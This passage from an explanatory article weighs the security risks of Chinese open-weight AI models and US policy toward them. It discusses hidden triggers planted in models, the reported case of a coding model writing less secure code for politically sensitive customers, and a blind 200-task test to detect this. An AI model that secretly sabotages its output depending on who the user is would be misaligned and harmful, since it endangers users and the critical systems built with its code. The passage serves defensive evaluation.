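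Chinese state media reject the security concerns altogether. In *How the US seeks to sideline Chinese open-source AI*, published in the state-run Global Times, Gao and Huang (2026) accuse the US of spreading fear, uncertainty and doubt. The newspaper has an interest in defending Chinese companies, and some American companies would benefit from restrictions on their competitors.

Tests can't rule out a rare trigger, so it makes sense to consider who might have planted one. A government with power over a laboratory could have a motive and an opportunity. The think tank CNAS (2026) argues that wide use of Chinese AI gives Chinese intelligence more possible targets even if nobody in Beijing acts deliberately. Running a model on an isolated machine offers only limited protection, because people take its output off the machine and use it. An insecure program is just as dangerous if the coding assistant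 that wrote it had no internet access.

A model's origin should therefore matter more when a hidden fault would be valuable to a foreign government and hard for the user to notice. It is a minor concern for the insurance company's summaries but a serious one for code that controls a power grid. A company in another country could reasonably ask the same questions about an American model.

A company that wants to use a Chinese coding model can also test for the behaviour CrowdStrike reported. It could give the model 200 programming tasks twice, once for a neutral customer and once for a customer connected to a politically sensitive subject. A reviewer who doesn't know which customer each program was written for could then count the security flaws. A clear difference between the two sets would be a good reason to reject the model. If there is none, the company would have some reassurance about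 the subjects it tested, but not about others.

The chairs' proposals are recommendations, not law. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, wrote in October that the US was relying on technical defences, domestic competition and limits on government purchases rather than a general ban. A bill moving through Congress in September would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). Most American companies can still choose a Chinese model, but those with government contracts should check their contract terms first.
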